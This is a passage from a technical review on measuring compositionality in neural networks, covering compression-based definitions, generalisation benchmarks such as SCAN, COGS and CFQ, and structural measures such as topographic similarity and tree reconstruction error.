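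They also built representations from small grammars with 100 words and five parts of speech. A grammar merges two neighbours at a time. In English, for example, "scared" and "cats" merge into a noun phrase, which then merges with "run". Each rule had its own matrix of 200 numbers, while a word's vector had only 10, so adding one rule lengthened the description about as much as adding twenty words. C(Z) fell as they added levels to the grammar or categories to each level.

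A more complex rule therefore lowers C(Z) unless it lets the representation express more, whereas the ladder of combination rules counts such a rule as more compositional. An English speaker's grammar could result in a lower score than a price list's addition because grammar is the more complex rule.

Most of these results follow directly from the formula. Elmoznino and colleagues wanted to check whether their definition agrees with their intuitions, and the results show that it does. They don't show that C(Z) predicts anything about a system's behaviour. The researchers expected representations with high C(Z) to generalise better to unseen combinations, but left the test for later work.

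### Tests on languages

For real systems, they measured only Cᴸ(Z), where the sentences are given. They estimated its denominator by prequential coding, which measures how quickly a network learns to predict the vectors from the sentences. The network predicts the first vector before any training, and they count the bits needed to correct the prediction. The network then trains on that example, predicts the next vector, and so on. If an untrained network gives four possible answers equal probability, the first answer takes 2 bits. Once training has raised the probability of the right answer to 0.9, an answer takes 0.15 bits.

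The sum over all examples covers both the rule and the leftover error. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes a simple model as one that needs few samples to learn. Researchers usually add the data in blocks because retraining after every example would take too long.

One test used languages that pairs of networks invented. A speaker network saw an object and sent a two-word message, and a listener network had to identify the object. Each of the 64 objects had two attributes with eight possible values each, and the vocabulary had eight words, so a perfectly compositional language was possible. In some runs, the experimenters regularly reset the networks and trained the new ones on messages from the previous generation. This procedure, called iterated learning, favours languages that are easy to learn.

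Listing the 64 objects takes 64 × 6 = 384 bits, which Elmoznino and colleagues used as K(Z). Without iterated learning, Cᴸ(Z) was 1, the lowest possible score, because the messages were so arbitrary that learning one did not help the network learn the others. With iterated learning, the code was much shorter and the score higher, in line with earlier studies that used topographic similarity. These results held across five random repeats. Having a meaningful minimum is an advantage over topographic similarity, which can only rank languages. But the speakers and listeners had trained on all 64 objects, so the scores don't measure how they would handle an unseen combination.

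The other test compared human languages. Elmoznino and colleagues used a model with 3.3 billion parameters to translate 414,010 English photo captions into French, Spanish, German and Japanese. They represented the meaning of each sentence with a vector from a multilingual model with 278 million parameters. They assumed that K(Z) was the same for every language instead of estimating it, so the scores are only relative. With German set to 1, the four languages scored roughly the same, and Japanese was slightly ahead.

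Elmoznino and colleagues took this as support for the view that all languages are about equally compositional, but the support is weak. All four sets of sentences were machine translations of the same simple captions, which may have made the languages look more alike than they are. To measure how hard the mapping was to learn, they also retrained the same kind of model that had produced the vectors and kept its original word vectors, so the scores don't reflect how hard it is to learn what the words mean. They acknowledged that the vectors were probably a flawed substitute for meaning, and they left out English because the model had probably seen far more of it.

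### Why C(Z) is hard to estimate

Measuring C(Z) itself requires finding the sentences as well as the rule. Elmoznino and colleagues suggested training one network to turn each vector into a string of discrete symbols, another to predict which strings are likely, and a third to rebuild the vector from the string. They didn't try it, and they warned that the result might depend on the networks' design, the training settings and the amount of data. Networks that pass information through discrete symbols are also hard to train, and often end up using only a few of the symbols.

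The choice of compressor affects the two scores differently. In the test with invented languages, K(Z) was a fixed number and prequential coding could only overestimate K(Z|Wᴸ). A poor learner would therefore make a language look less compositional than it was. For C(Z), we would have to estimate both the numerator and the denominator, so the score could be too high or too low.

The estimate also assumes that the shortest program uses sentences. If a representation has a different short description, such as a few continuous variables, the estimate of K(Z) will be far too high. Elmoznino and colleagues accept this because they want to know whether representations resemble symbolic thought, and they suggest that the definition could be extended to continuous components. Until then, a low score may mean only that the components are continuous. For example, the position of an arm depends in a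 regular way on the angles of the shoulder and elbow, which vary continuously instead of taking discrete values as words do.

### Measuring new structure instead

Kolmogorov complexity is also high for random noise, which has no structure at all. Elmoznino (2025) therefore proposed a different definition, which Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, developed further. It splits the shortest description of an object into a model, which captures the regularities, and the remaining details. If several models give equally short descriptions, the simplest one counts. The definition then divides the object *x* into parts *a* and *b* and asks how much the model of the whole adds to the models of the parts:

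C(*a*, *b* → *x*) = K(*m*ₓ | *m*ₐ, *m*_b).

For example, suppose each half of a computer program calculates the length of a vector once. Adding a separate function for this shortens the whole program but would not shorten either half alone, so joining the halves reveals new structure. The score is about zero if the halves are unrelated, because the whole then needs only the functions that each half already had. It is also about zero if both halves use the same functions.

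More samples no longer raise the score indefinitely, because further sentences add nothing to the model once it contains the table of words from the worked example. Elmoznino connects this to unseen combinations, arguing that a model can handle new data without further learning only if the data adds no new structure. For example, a red square adds no new structure to a model that already has red, square and the rule for combining them.

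But the new measure doesn't replace C(Z), because it measures something different. Suppose the 100,000 vectors in the worked example arrive one at a time. The new structure adds up to roughly the size of the final table, which is 800 bits for the table of words and 3.2 million bits for the arbitrary table of whole sentences. The arbitrary table scores far higher on the new measure because it contains more material that recurs, but it scores far lower on C(Z).

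Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues tested the definition by evolving strings of 128 symbols for 2,000 generations. Strings selected for new structure at every scale had more deeply nested patterns than strings selected for total structure, even though they needed fewer and shorter rules. This measure is uncomputable too, and Elmoznino and colleagues haven't yet shown that different compressors give similar scores. The score also depends on how we divide the object into parts. They conjecture that the best division is the one that yields the most new structure in total, but for now the user has to choose the parts, a choice that C(Z) was supposed to make unnecessary.

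## How is compositional behaviour tested, and how did small networks do?

To test compositional generalisation, researchers include every component in training but hold back some combinations, as in the earlier example of training on twelve coloured shapes and testing on the other four. Splitting the data at random, the usual practice in machine learning, is a weaker test because most test items closely resemble training items.

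Experimenters can make the test harder by holding back more combinations from training, every combination that contains a certain component, or everything above a certain length. The experiments below date mostly from 2017 to 2021, and nearly all the networks learned a single artificial task from scratch. Their scores don't show what current large models can do.

### Chains of lookup tables

Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, devised a task whose components require only memorisation. Each component is a lookup table that maps the eight three-bit strings to the same eight strings, with no two inputs sharing an output. If table *g* turns 000 into 010 and table *c* turns 010 into 101, applying *g* and then *c* turns 000 into 101. The network had to output the intermediate result followed by the final one, 010101.

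The researchers made eight tables, which give 64 ordered pairs if a table can also follow itself. For each pair, they withheld two of the eight input strings from training, which left 128 test items. A network could answer all of them if it had learned the eight tables and learned that "gc" means *g* followed by *c*.

The researchers trained 50,000 recurrent networks of identical design, first on single tables and then on single tables and pairs together. Most networks learned the training items, but they averaged only 19.6% on the test items. About 2% scored above 80%, and 0.75% (roughly 375 networks) scored above 90%. For comparison, networks averaged 4.6% when the names of the pairs had no consistent relation to the tables.

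In a separate experiment, Liška and colleagues directly trained a network's inner units to keep track of the current table, the next table and the digits so far. The network then got 96% of all items right, although it had learned the contents of the tables only one at a time. So a network of this kind can do the task well, but training on examples rarely produces one that does.

Whether a network found a compositional solution depended largely on chance. Liška and colleagues took one of the most successful networks and one of the least successful, and retrained each 1,000 times from its original starting weights. They found that the starting weights had no effect on the odds of success, and concluded that the random order of the training examples mattered more.

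Even the successful networks composed only in a limited sense, because they didn't generalise well to pairs of tables that were missing from training. When the researchers trained networks only on pairs, never on individual tables, the share that scored above 90% rose to 5.55%. Liška and colleagues inferred that the networks treated "gc" as a single label and worked out their own versions of the tables while learning the pairs.

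### New uses for a known word

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands for an imaginary robot. The commands use 13 words, and a network has to translate each command into a sequence made up of six kinds of action. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK.

Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of a recurrent network and ran each one five times. The table shows the average accuracy of the best version in each experiment.

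| Commands held back for the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| Every longer command containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Every longer command containing "jump" | 1.2% |
| Every command that needs more than 22 actions | 20.8% |

The networks didn't need many examples to do well on a random split. One of them handled 93% of new commands correctly after training on 4% of the commands. But the network mostly had to join commands it had already seen. Even with 2% of the commands in training, every test command without "and" or "after" had also appeared in training.

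In both tests, the network had often seen the held-back command, but only on its own. It did far better on "turn left" than on "jump" because the action LTURN also occurs in the correct response to commands such as "walk left", so the network had practised producing it among other actions. It had only ever produced JUMP in response to the single word "jump".

The network's representations show the same difference. On a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, the similarity between "run" and "look" was 0.73, while the command most similar to "jump" scored only 0.15. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that the test might be unfair, because the network had little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. They then added some longer "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands rose to 38.3% with 8 added commands and 88.4%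 with 32. The network could learn the pattern gradually from these examples, but a system that had learned a general rule would have needed only the word "jump" itself.

*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) avoided the problem of the isolated word by testing familiar words in new combinations, such as "jump around right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019), this follow-up found considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation but still concluded that the networks had not learned compositionally.

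*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses sentences closer to ordinary English, which the network has to translate into logical forms. The logical form of "A cat smiled" states that there is a cat and that it is the agent of a smiling event. One of the 24,155 training examples contains "hedgehog" as the subject of a sentence, and the test includes sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the object. Hadley's strong systematicity requires this ability to use a word in a new position.

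COGS has 21 such cases, with 1,000 test sentences for each. A transformer and two kinds of recurrent network scored 96–99% on ordinary new sentences but averaged only 16–35% on the 21 cases. Making the transformer five times as large did not help. All three networks did better with 100 examples of each key word instead of one, but this remedy applies only to cases that involve a new use of a word. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) argues that these cases amount to filling in fixed templates, which makes them a weak test of composition.

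### Longer and deeper combinations

COGS also tests new sentence structures. In training, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects, but in the test such phrases are subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned". Other test sentences have more levels of nesting than the training maximum of two. All the networks scored zero or close to it on these cases. They almost completely failed even at three to five levels, which people can follow for the kinds of nesting that Kim and Linzen used.

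Failures like these may have little to do with composition, because longer sentences are also harder to write out. Conversely, SCAN's length test measures more than length. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, point out that a command such as "walk around left thrice" needs 24 actions. Training commands are limited to 22 actions, so none can have this form, but about 80% of the test commands contain it. A network might fail them because they are long or because it has never seen "around" combined with "thrice".

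Newman and colleagues separated the two possible causes by raising the limit so that the training set included this combination. They also examined a third possible cause, which was the network having to predict where an output ends. Networks normally learn to end each output with a special marker, so they trained some networks without the marker and stopped their outputs at the correct length.

Training a recurrent network without the end marker raised its accuracy from 16% to 61% with the original limit of 22 actions, and from 67% to 100% with a limit of 32. Blocking the marker only during the test gave just 18% at the original limit, so learning to predict the end had apparently also affected how the network produced the actions before it. The effect depends on the network, however. Lake and Baroni's best network on this test, which was of a different recurrent type, improved from 20.8%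 to 60.2% when they only prevented it from stopping early.

In COGS, 90.3% of the errors on deeply nested sentences were outputs that ended too early, but the network might not have finished them correctly. Hupkes and colleagues checked this on a different task and found that only 6–22% of the wrong answers, depending on the network, were fragments of the correct answer, so stopping too early was a real problem there but not the main one.

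### Grading the difficulty of a test

Holding back "jump" creates only one of many possible gaps in the training data. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) proposed measuring how much the training and test sets differ across all their combinations at once. In a good test, the two sets should contain the same components ("atoms") in similar proportions but very different combinations ("compounds"). For example, a network might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then have to answer "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?"

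Suppose item *k* makes up a share *p*ₖ of the training set and *q*ₖ of the test set. The similarity of the two sets is the Chernoff coefficient,

C_α(P‖Q) = Σₖ *p*ₖ^α *q*ₖ^(1−α),

which is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the sets have nothing in common. The divergence is 1 − C_α. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds.

An invented example shows the reason for the lower value of α. Suppose the test set is half red squares and half blue circles, while the training set is half red circles and half blue squares. Both sets are half red and half square, so the atom divergence is 0. They share no compounds, so the compound divergence is 1. If we change the training set so that red squares and blue circles each make up 1% of it, the compound divergence drops to 0.32, whereas with α = 0.5 it would still be 0.86. A low α makes the measure depend much more on whether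 a combination occurs in training than on how often it occurs.

To apply the measure, Keysers and colleagues created the Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), a set of 239,357 English questions, many about films, each with a matching database query. Because they generated every question from known rules, they could count the rules as atoms and the ways of combining them as compounds. An algorithm then assigned questions to the training or test set one at a time, keeping the atom divergence at or below 0.02 while moving the compound divergence towards a chosen value.

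A recurrent network and two kinds of transformer got 97–99% of the queries right on a random split, but only 15–19% when compound divergence was at its maximum of about 0.7. Across all the splits, accuracy was closely related to compound divergence, with an R² of 0.81–0.88 (1 is a perfect linear relation), but only weakly related to differences in length, with an R² of 0.11–0.22. According to *-CFQ* (2020), the relation between accuracy and compound divergence also holds for networks designed for compositional generalisation.

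A given divergence doesn't mean the same thing for every task, though. When Keysers and colleagues divided SCAN in the same way, accuracy stayed close to 100% up to a divergence of about 0.2, unlike on CFQ, but fell to 1–6% at the maximum divergence. SCAN is the simpler task, with 38 rules to CFQ's 443.

Kim and Linzen objected that a split with high divergence might not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. A low score on CFQ shows that the network has trouble with new combinations, but a low score on the hedgehog sentences also shows which ones. However, a researcher who chooses the gaps by hand may happen to pick unusually easy or hard ones, so the two approaches are complementary.

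### Five tests on one task

Hupkes and colleagues thought researchers disagreed about whether networks were compositional partly because they were testing different things. So they designed five tests and ran them all on one artificial task, in which a network carries out instructions for editing strings. For example, "echo remove_first D K , E F" means drop the first string, D K, and then repeat the last item of the second, which gives E F F.

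They compared a recurrent network, a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring items in small groups, and a transformer.

| Test | What the score measures | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | Accuracy on new instructions | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| Systematicity | Accuracy on pairs of functions that never occurred together in training | 53% | 56% | 72% |
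| Productivity | Accuracy on nine or more functions, after training on up to eight | 30% | 31% | 50% |
| Substitutivity | Same answer after a synonym replaces a function's name | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Localism | Same answer when the network has to work one step at a time | 46% | 59% | 54% |
| Overgeneralisation | Peak rate of applying a rule to its exceptions | 68% | 79% | 88% |

The first two tests resemble those in SCAN. To test substitutivity, Hupkes and colleagues gave four functions a second name. In the harder version shown here, the second name appeared only in very short instructions. A network might give the same answer for both names because it had learned each one separately, so the researchers also looked at cases where at least one answer was wrong. The transformer gave the same wrong answer for both names in 34% of these cases, and the other two networks did so in 14% or fewer,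 so none fully treated the names as synonyms.

The overgeneralisation test checks whether a network applies a rule to exceptions, as children do when they say "goed" instead of "went". Hupkes and colleagues gave a few pairs of functions an irregular meaning whenever they occurred together. Early in training, all three networks often gave the answer the regular rule would produce, even though every relevant training example contradicted it. This is good evidence that they had learned the rule, because they couldn't have memorised an answer they had never seen. As training continued, the convolutional network and the transformer learned the exceptions too, while the recurrent network had more trouble.

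More recently, Duneau applied four of the five tests to small quantum and neural models. The fifth test, for localism, was unnecessary because those models combine their inputs locally by design.

### What later small networks solved

Many of the low scores turned out to depend on details of the networks and their training. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) repeated several of these tests with small transformers and only modest changes. The table compares their best results with those of earlier transformers.

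| Test | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| COGS | 35% | 81% |
| Hupkes and colleagues' systematicity test | 72% | 96% |
| Hupkes and colleagues' productivity test | 50% | 85% |
| SCAN, training on up to 26 actions | 0% | 100% |
| SCAN, training on up to 22 actions | 0% | 20% |
| CFQ, maximum compound divergence | 19% | 20% |

One change was to train for longer. Kim and Linzen had stopped training when the network no longer improved on ordinary sentences, a common precaution called early stopping. But the network reaches almost 100% on ordinary sentences long before it stops improving on the new combinations. Turning off early stopping in the original code alone raised the COGS score from 35% to 65%. Most of the remaining gain came from adjusting the learning rate and the relative sizes of the numbers that encode words and positions.

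Another change was to encode how far apart two words are instead of each word's position in the sequence. Position 30 never occurs in training on short sequences, but words two places apart occur often. A third change was to use the same weights in every layer. In a standard transformer, each layer can apply only the operations it has learned, so a network trained only on examples where "repeat" comes before "reverse" might learn each in a different layer and be unable to apply them in the opposite order. With shared weights, every layer can apply both.

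The last two changes together solved SCAN's length test once the training set included commands such as "walk around left thrice". Without those commands, accuracy was still only 20%, and the results on CFQ hardly changed. Csordás and colleagues had largely solved the problem of length, but not the problem of unseen combinations. Newman and colleagues note that another system had already scored perfectly on the original length test, but its neural network searched for SCAN's grammar instead of producing the actions itself.

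More specialised designs solved or improved on other tests. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) substantially improved performance on "jump" by processing a word's role separately from its meaning. Kim and Linzen report that a network by Jonathan Gordon and colleagues, which treats similar words as interchangeable by design, solved all of SCAN's tests of this kind. Other researchers made progress with meta-learning, in which a network practises on many related tasks. In *The Neural Data Router* (2021), Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber changed how a transformer passes information between its layers, and it reached 100% accuracy on chains of lookup tables longer than those in training.

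Designs that solved one test often didn't work on others. Csordás and colleagues noted that designs inspired by SCAN had brought only limited gains elsewhere. *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (2021) found that changes to small transformers produced large gains on some tasks and none on others. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (2024) concludes that sharing weights helps on most tasks, while the best way to encode position depends on the task.

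### What a score can't show

A correct answer may come from a shortcut. Lake and Baroni's network got about 90% of the new "turn left" commands right. In a typical run it made only 45 mistakes, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. The network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", although the second should be easier for anyone who understands the words. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues more generally that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

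Hupkes and colleagues designed the localism test to expose shortcuts. They had each network carry out the innermost instruction first, replaced that instruction with the network's answer, and repeated this until no instructions were left. A network that normally worked through the functions in this order would give the same final answer as when it received the whole instruction at once, but all three networks often gave a different one.

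Many of the discrepancies arose when an intermediate string was longer than five items, the longest that any function had received directly in training. A network might handle "reverse echo A B C D E" but fail on "reverse A B C D E E", which has the same correct answer. Hupkes and colleagues suspected that it had learned "reverse echo" as a single operation. That would also explain why the transformer got 92% of ordinary instructions right but only 72% of those with new pairs of functions. When they tested functions individually, the recurrent network's accuracy dropped to zero once strings reached six items, so it seemed not to have learned any function in a general form.

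A wrong answer can be equally misleading, because most of these tests count an output as wrong if even one symbol is incorrect. In COGS, the logical form must number each person, thing and event by the position of its word in the sentence, and these numbers have nothing to do with the sentence's meaning. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of the format that greatly affect scores, and argues that they cast doubt on whether COGS tests networks' ability to work out meanings.

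Kim and Linzen had anticipated part of this problem. They found that only 0.5% of the incorrect outputs for deeply nested sentences were correct apart from the numbering. But this check can't rule out that having to produce unfamiliar numbers also disrupted the rest of the output.

A low score may also reflect a particular training run more than the network's design. Csordás and colleagues found that changing the random seed from 1 to 2 in the original COGS code cut accuracy to 2.5%. They also found that networks with very different scores on new combinations scored almost the same on ordinary test items, so researchers can't use ordinary items to choose the best network. Choosing it by its score on the new combinations risks tuning it to that test. They recommended providing a separate set of new combinations for development, with a harder set for the final test.

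## Do measures of internal structure predict compositional behaviour?

We can't tell from test scores alone whether a network reuses components, and C(Z) is so hard to estimate that Elmoznino and colleagues did not try it on trained networks. Researchers have therefore turned to simpler measures of structure, some for codes or invented languages and others for a network's internal activity or weights. Such a measure is most useful if systems that score well on it also respond correctly to unseen combinations.

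### Topographic similarity

Topographic similarity measures whether similar things have similar codes. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) traces it to Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby's work on how languages emerge. To calculate it, we need a list of objects, with the attributes and code of each. For every pair of objects, we count the attributes that differ and the changes needed to turn one code into the other. The score is the correlation between the two counts across all pairs, so it can be at most 1.

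Two codes for Ren's four objects illustrate this. In the first code, a blue box is 00, a blue circle 01, a red box 10 and a red circle 11. The second code swaps the last two, so a red box is 11 and a red circle is 10.

| Pair of objects | Attributes that differ | Digits that differ, first code | Digits that differ, second code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue box, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue box, red box | 1 | 1 | 2 |
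| Blue box, red circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Blue circle, red box | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Blue circle, red circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red box, red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first code matches the attributes exactly and scores 1. The second scores −0.5, although it loses no information. Every object still has its own code, and the first digit still gives the colour. The other 15 codes that Ren calls holistic also score −0.5, while the 8 compositional ones score 1.

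*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure that would give this code a higher score. The measure, positional disentanglement, is high when each position in a message carries information about only one attribute. For each position, we take the information it gives about its best attribute, subtract the information it gives about the second best, and divide by the total information in that position. The code's score is the average over positions. In the second code, the first digit scores 1 and the second digit scores 0, because the second digit alone gives no information about either colour or shape. The code therefore scores 0.5.

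### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, asked how closely a truly compositional system could imitate the representations we observe. We first have to say how each input is built from its components, for example that a red circle consists of "red" and "circle". We also choose a rule for combining vectors, such as addition, and a way to measure the distance between two vectors. A computer then searches for the component vectors that, once combined, come closest to the observed representations. The average distance that remains is the tree reconstruction error:

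TRE = (1/*n*) Σᵢ δ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *f̂*(*d*ᵢ)),

where *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the observed representation of input *i*, *f̂*(*d*ᵢ) is the best imitation built from its components, and δ is the distance between them. Unlike the other scores so far, a low value means a high degree of compositionality, and zero means that the imitation is perfect.

With addition as the rule, the first code above has an error of zero, because we can set "red" to 10, "circle" to 01, and "blue" and "box" to 00. No choice of vectors works for the second code. The blue box and the red circle would have to add up to the same total as the blue circle and the red box, since both pairs contain the same four components. But the second digits add up to 0 for the first pair and 2 for the other. If we measure distance by adding up the differences between digits, the lowest possible average error is 0.5.

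If we allowed the rule "flip the second digit when the object is red", the error would drop to zero. Andreas proved that when each input has its own description in terms of components, for any set of representations there is some rule that reproduces it perfectly. The error therefore means something only if we restrict the rules beforehand. Zadrozny's result raised the same difficulty for definitions of compositionality in general.

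Andreas checked the measure against human judgement by applying it to vectors that a network had learned for two-word phrases from 250 million words of news text. "Application form" and "polo shirt" had some of the lowest errors, while "lip service" and "nest egg" had some of the highest. Phrases that people rated as more compositional tended to have lower errors, but the correlation was modest (−0.34).

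### Languages that networks invent

Much of the evidence about behaviour comes from games between a speaker network and a listener network, like the one Elmoznino and colleagues used. Once the two networks have developed a language, experimenters can test whether it works for unseen combinations.

Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks to communicate about two objects at a time, holding back a third of the possible inputs. Languages with a lower tree reconstruction error had a smaller gap between training and test performance (*r* = 0.50), but they also tended to earn lower rewards (*r* = 0.57). Some speakers had learned to send the same message whatever they saw. Such a language is perfectly compositional by tree reconstruction error, although its C(Z) score would be the lowest possible. Its performance does not drop on new inputs because it was already poor in training.

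The link with the generalisation gap remained when Andreas looked only at fairly successful pairs, but there were many exceptions. For example, two pairs whose languages had errors of 4.30 and 2.96 earned almost the same reward on the held-back inputs (0.61 and 0.59).

Chaabouni and colleagues found an even weaker relation. In their game, each object had two to four attributes with 4 to 100 values each, and the listener had to reconstruct every attribute from the message. They held back 10% of the combinations and kept only the pairs of networks that had learned the training objects almost perfectly. They compared accuracy on unseen combinations with topographic similarity, positional disentanglement and a third measure that ignores the order of symbols. At least one of the three measures correlated significantly with accuracy in only 4 of 141 versions of the game, roughly what chance would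 produce.

Most versions had only ten runs, too few to detect any but the strongest correlations. Chaabouni and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from a version they examined in detail, with two attributes of 100 values each. Among the languages with over 98% accuracy on unseen combinations, topographic similarity ranged from 0.11 to 0.64.

One of these languages shows how a messy code can generalise. Its messages had three symbols, although two would have been enough. The third symbol mostly gave the first attribute, and the second mostly gave the second attribute. When the researchers shuffled the other two symbols between messages, the listener still got the first attribute right 89% of the time from the third symbol alone. The first symbol was almost useless by itself, but restoring it alongside the third raised accuracy on that attribute to 100%. It resolved cases that the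 other symbols left ambiguous, much as a neighbouring word can clarify which meaning of "light" a speaker intends.

The size of the game did predict accuracy. The networks failed completely on unseen combinations when the two attributes had ten values each, but did almost perfectly when they had 100. Larger games provide more training examples, but that wasn't the only reason. When Chaabouni and colleagues kept the number of sampled objects at 10,000 but drew them from larger sets of possible objects, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 22.8%, because each value now appeared with a smaller share of the other values.

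A high score for positional disentanglement seems to be a fairly good sign of high accuracy, though we can infer little from a low one. Of the languages with positional disentanglement above 0.5, 90% had an accuracy above 80%, compared with only 11% of those with topographic similarity above 0.5. These percentages pool games of every size, so they partly reflect which games tend to produce high scores.

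Topographic similarity predicts generalisation even less well when networks play communication games with photographs. *Emergent Communication* (2022) found that changes which improved generalisation in these games didn't consistently raise topographic similarity. This may be because the measure depends on a distance between meanings, which is easy to define for lists of attributes but not for photographs.

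### Languages that networks have to learn

The results look quite different when a new network has to learn an existing language. Chaabouni and colleagues took pairs of networks that generalised well, froze each speaker, and trained a new listener from scratch. In the game with 100 values per attribute, topographic similarity correlated with the new listener's accuracy on unseen combinations (0.79) and with its learning speed (0.87). For a listener with a different design, these correlations were lower but still significant, at 0.48 and 0.35 respectively.

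The original listener developed alongside the speaker, so the two could settle on almost any code that worked. A new listener has to learn the code from examples, which is easier if the code is regular. Topographic similarity may therefore predict how easily a language can be taught better than it predicts how well the original pair uses it.

Galke, Ram and Raviv (2024), in *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure*, reached a similar conclusion with languages that groups of people had invented. The ten languages described four shapes moving in different directions, and their topographic similarity ranged from 0.09 to 0.85. They trained 100 recurrent networks on each language, using 23 labelled scenes, and then had the networks label new scenes. Networks trained on more structured languages labelled the new scenes more systematically. The language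 model GPT-3.5 and human learners showed the same pattern.

Part of this agreement is built into the method. The new scenes had no correct labels, so Galke and colleagues scored systematicity by correlating differences in meaning with differences between labels, which is almost how they had measured the languages' structure. Even a network that accurately copied the style of an unstructured language would have received a low score. But they also found that networks' labels were closer to people's when the language was more structured, a result that doesn't depend on the same correlation.

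Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, showed that the task matters as much as the language. They wrote two languages by hand for objects with two attributes of 31 values each. In the first, each symbol gives one attribute. In the second, one symbol gives the difference between the two attributes and the other gives their sum, starting again from 0 after 30. An object with the values 5 and 3 is "5 3" in the first language and "2 8" in the second. By the usual measures, only the first is compositional.

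They trained new listeners on each language, holding back a fifth of the objects. The table shows accuracy on the held-back objects for one of their two types of recurrent network. The other type had almost the same accuracy.

| What the listener has to report | One attribute per symbol | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| The two attributes | 97% | 8% |
| Their difference and sum | 6% | 97% |
| Other mixtures of the two | 0% | 0% |

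Both languages use the same set of messages, so the difference must come from how they match the task. If we take the sum and the difference as the components, the second language is the compositional one. So a measure of structure predicts behaviour only if it uses the components that the task requires. For some tasks, the choice of components hardly matters. When the objects were points on a plane and the listener had to report their coordinates, rotating the axes by 45 degrees made little difference, because the network's last layer can learn a rotated set of outputs just as easily.

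### Homomorphism error

The measures described so far apply mainly to messages. In *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, An and Du (2026) examined the vectors inside a network. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves the way things combine, so that the representation of a whole follows from the representations of its parts. Homomorphism error measures how far a network falls short of this. To calculate it, they collect the network's vectors for parts of a command, such as "jump" and "twice", and train a small additional model to predict the vector for "jump twice". The error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the network's own vector. The measure resembles tree reconstruction error, except that the vectors for the parts come from the network instead of from a search.

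The experiments used small transformers trained from scratch on a task modelled on SCAN, in which "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP and "look then walk" becomes LOOK WALK. In the main experiment, training commands contained at most two action words, while test commands contained five to twelve. The test therefore mostly measured how well the networks handled longer commands, which included unseen combinations of familiar components. As in SCAN's length test, a network could fail for reasons unrelated to composition.

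To produce networks of varying quality, An and Du added up to 15 meaningless words, such as "foo", at random positions in the training commands. As the number of these words rose, average test accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%, while the homomorphism error for phrases like "jump twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. In a curve fitted to the averages for each noise level, the error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.73). But accuracy varied by only about five percentage points, and the meaningless words could have both lowered accuracy and raised the error without one affecting the other.

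The error was less informative about other differences between networks. Increasing the number of layers from one to ten had little effect on the error or the accuracy. Networks trained only on commands with a single action word had much higher errors and lower accuracy, but their training data never included "then", so they would have done poorly on the longer commands anyway.

An and Du also tried lowering the error directly by adding it to the training loss. They compared networks trained with and without this penalty, using the same noise levels and five random seeds for both. The penalty reduced the error (*p* = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴) and improved test accuracy (*p* = 0.023). This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the amount of noise was the same in both groups.

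However, there is a problem with how they calculated the penalty. They defined the vector for "jump twice" as the average of the network's vectors for "jump" and "twice" within the phrase. The additional model received both vectors as input, so in principle it could predict their average perfectly for any network, compositional or not. Any remaining error was at least partly the additional model's failure to learn to take an average. The penalty may have helped for a different reason, for example by discouraging large or erratic vectors. Comparing it with a penalty that did only that would help to show whether this was the case. The experiment shows that this training method improved accuracy, but not that it did so by making the representations more compositional.

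### Cross-condition generalisation

Neuroscientists often study what a brain region represents by training a decoder, a simple classifier that predicts something about the situation from the activity of many neurons. Normally they train it on some trials from every condition and test it on other trials from the same conditions. A decoder can pass this test even if each condition's activity pattern is arbitrary, as long as the patterns differ.

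In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) used a stricter test called cross-condition generalisation performance, which measures a decoder's accuracy on conditions left out of its training. For example, we could train a decoder to tell red from blue using only circles and then test it on squares. They average the results over the different ways of choosing the training conditions. A score of 1 means the decoder is always correct in the new conditions, and 0.5 is chance.

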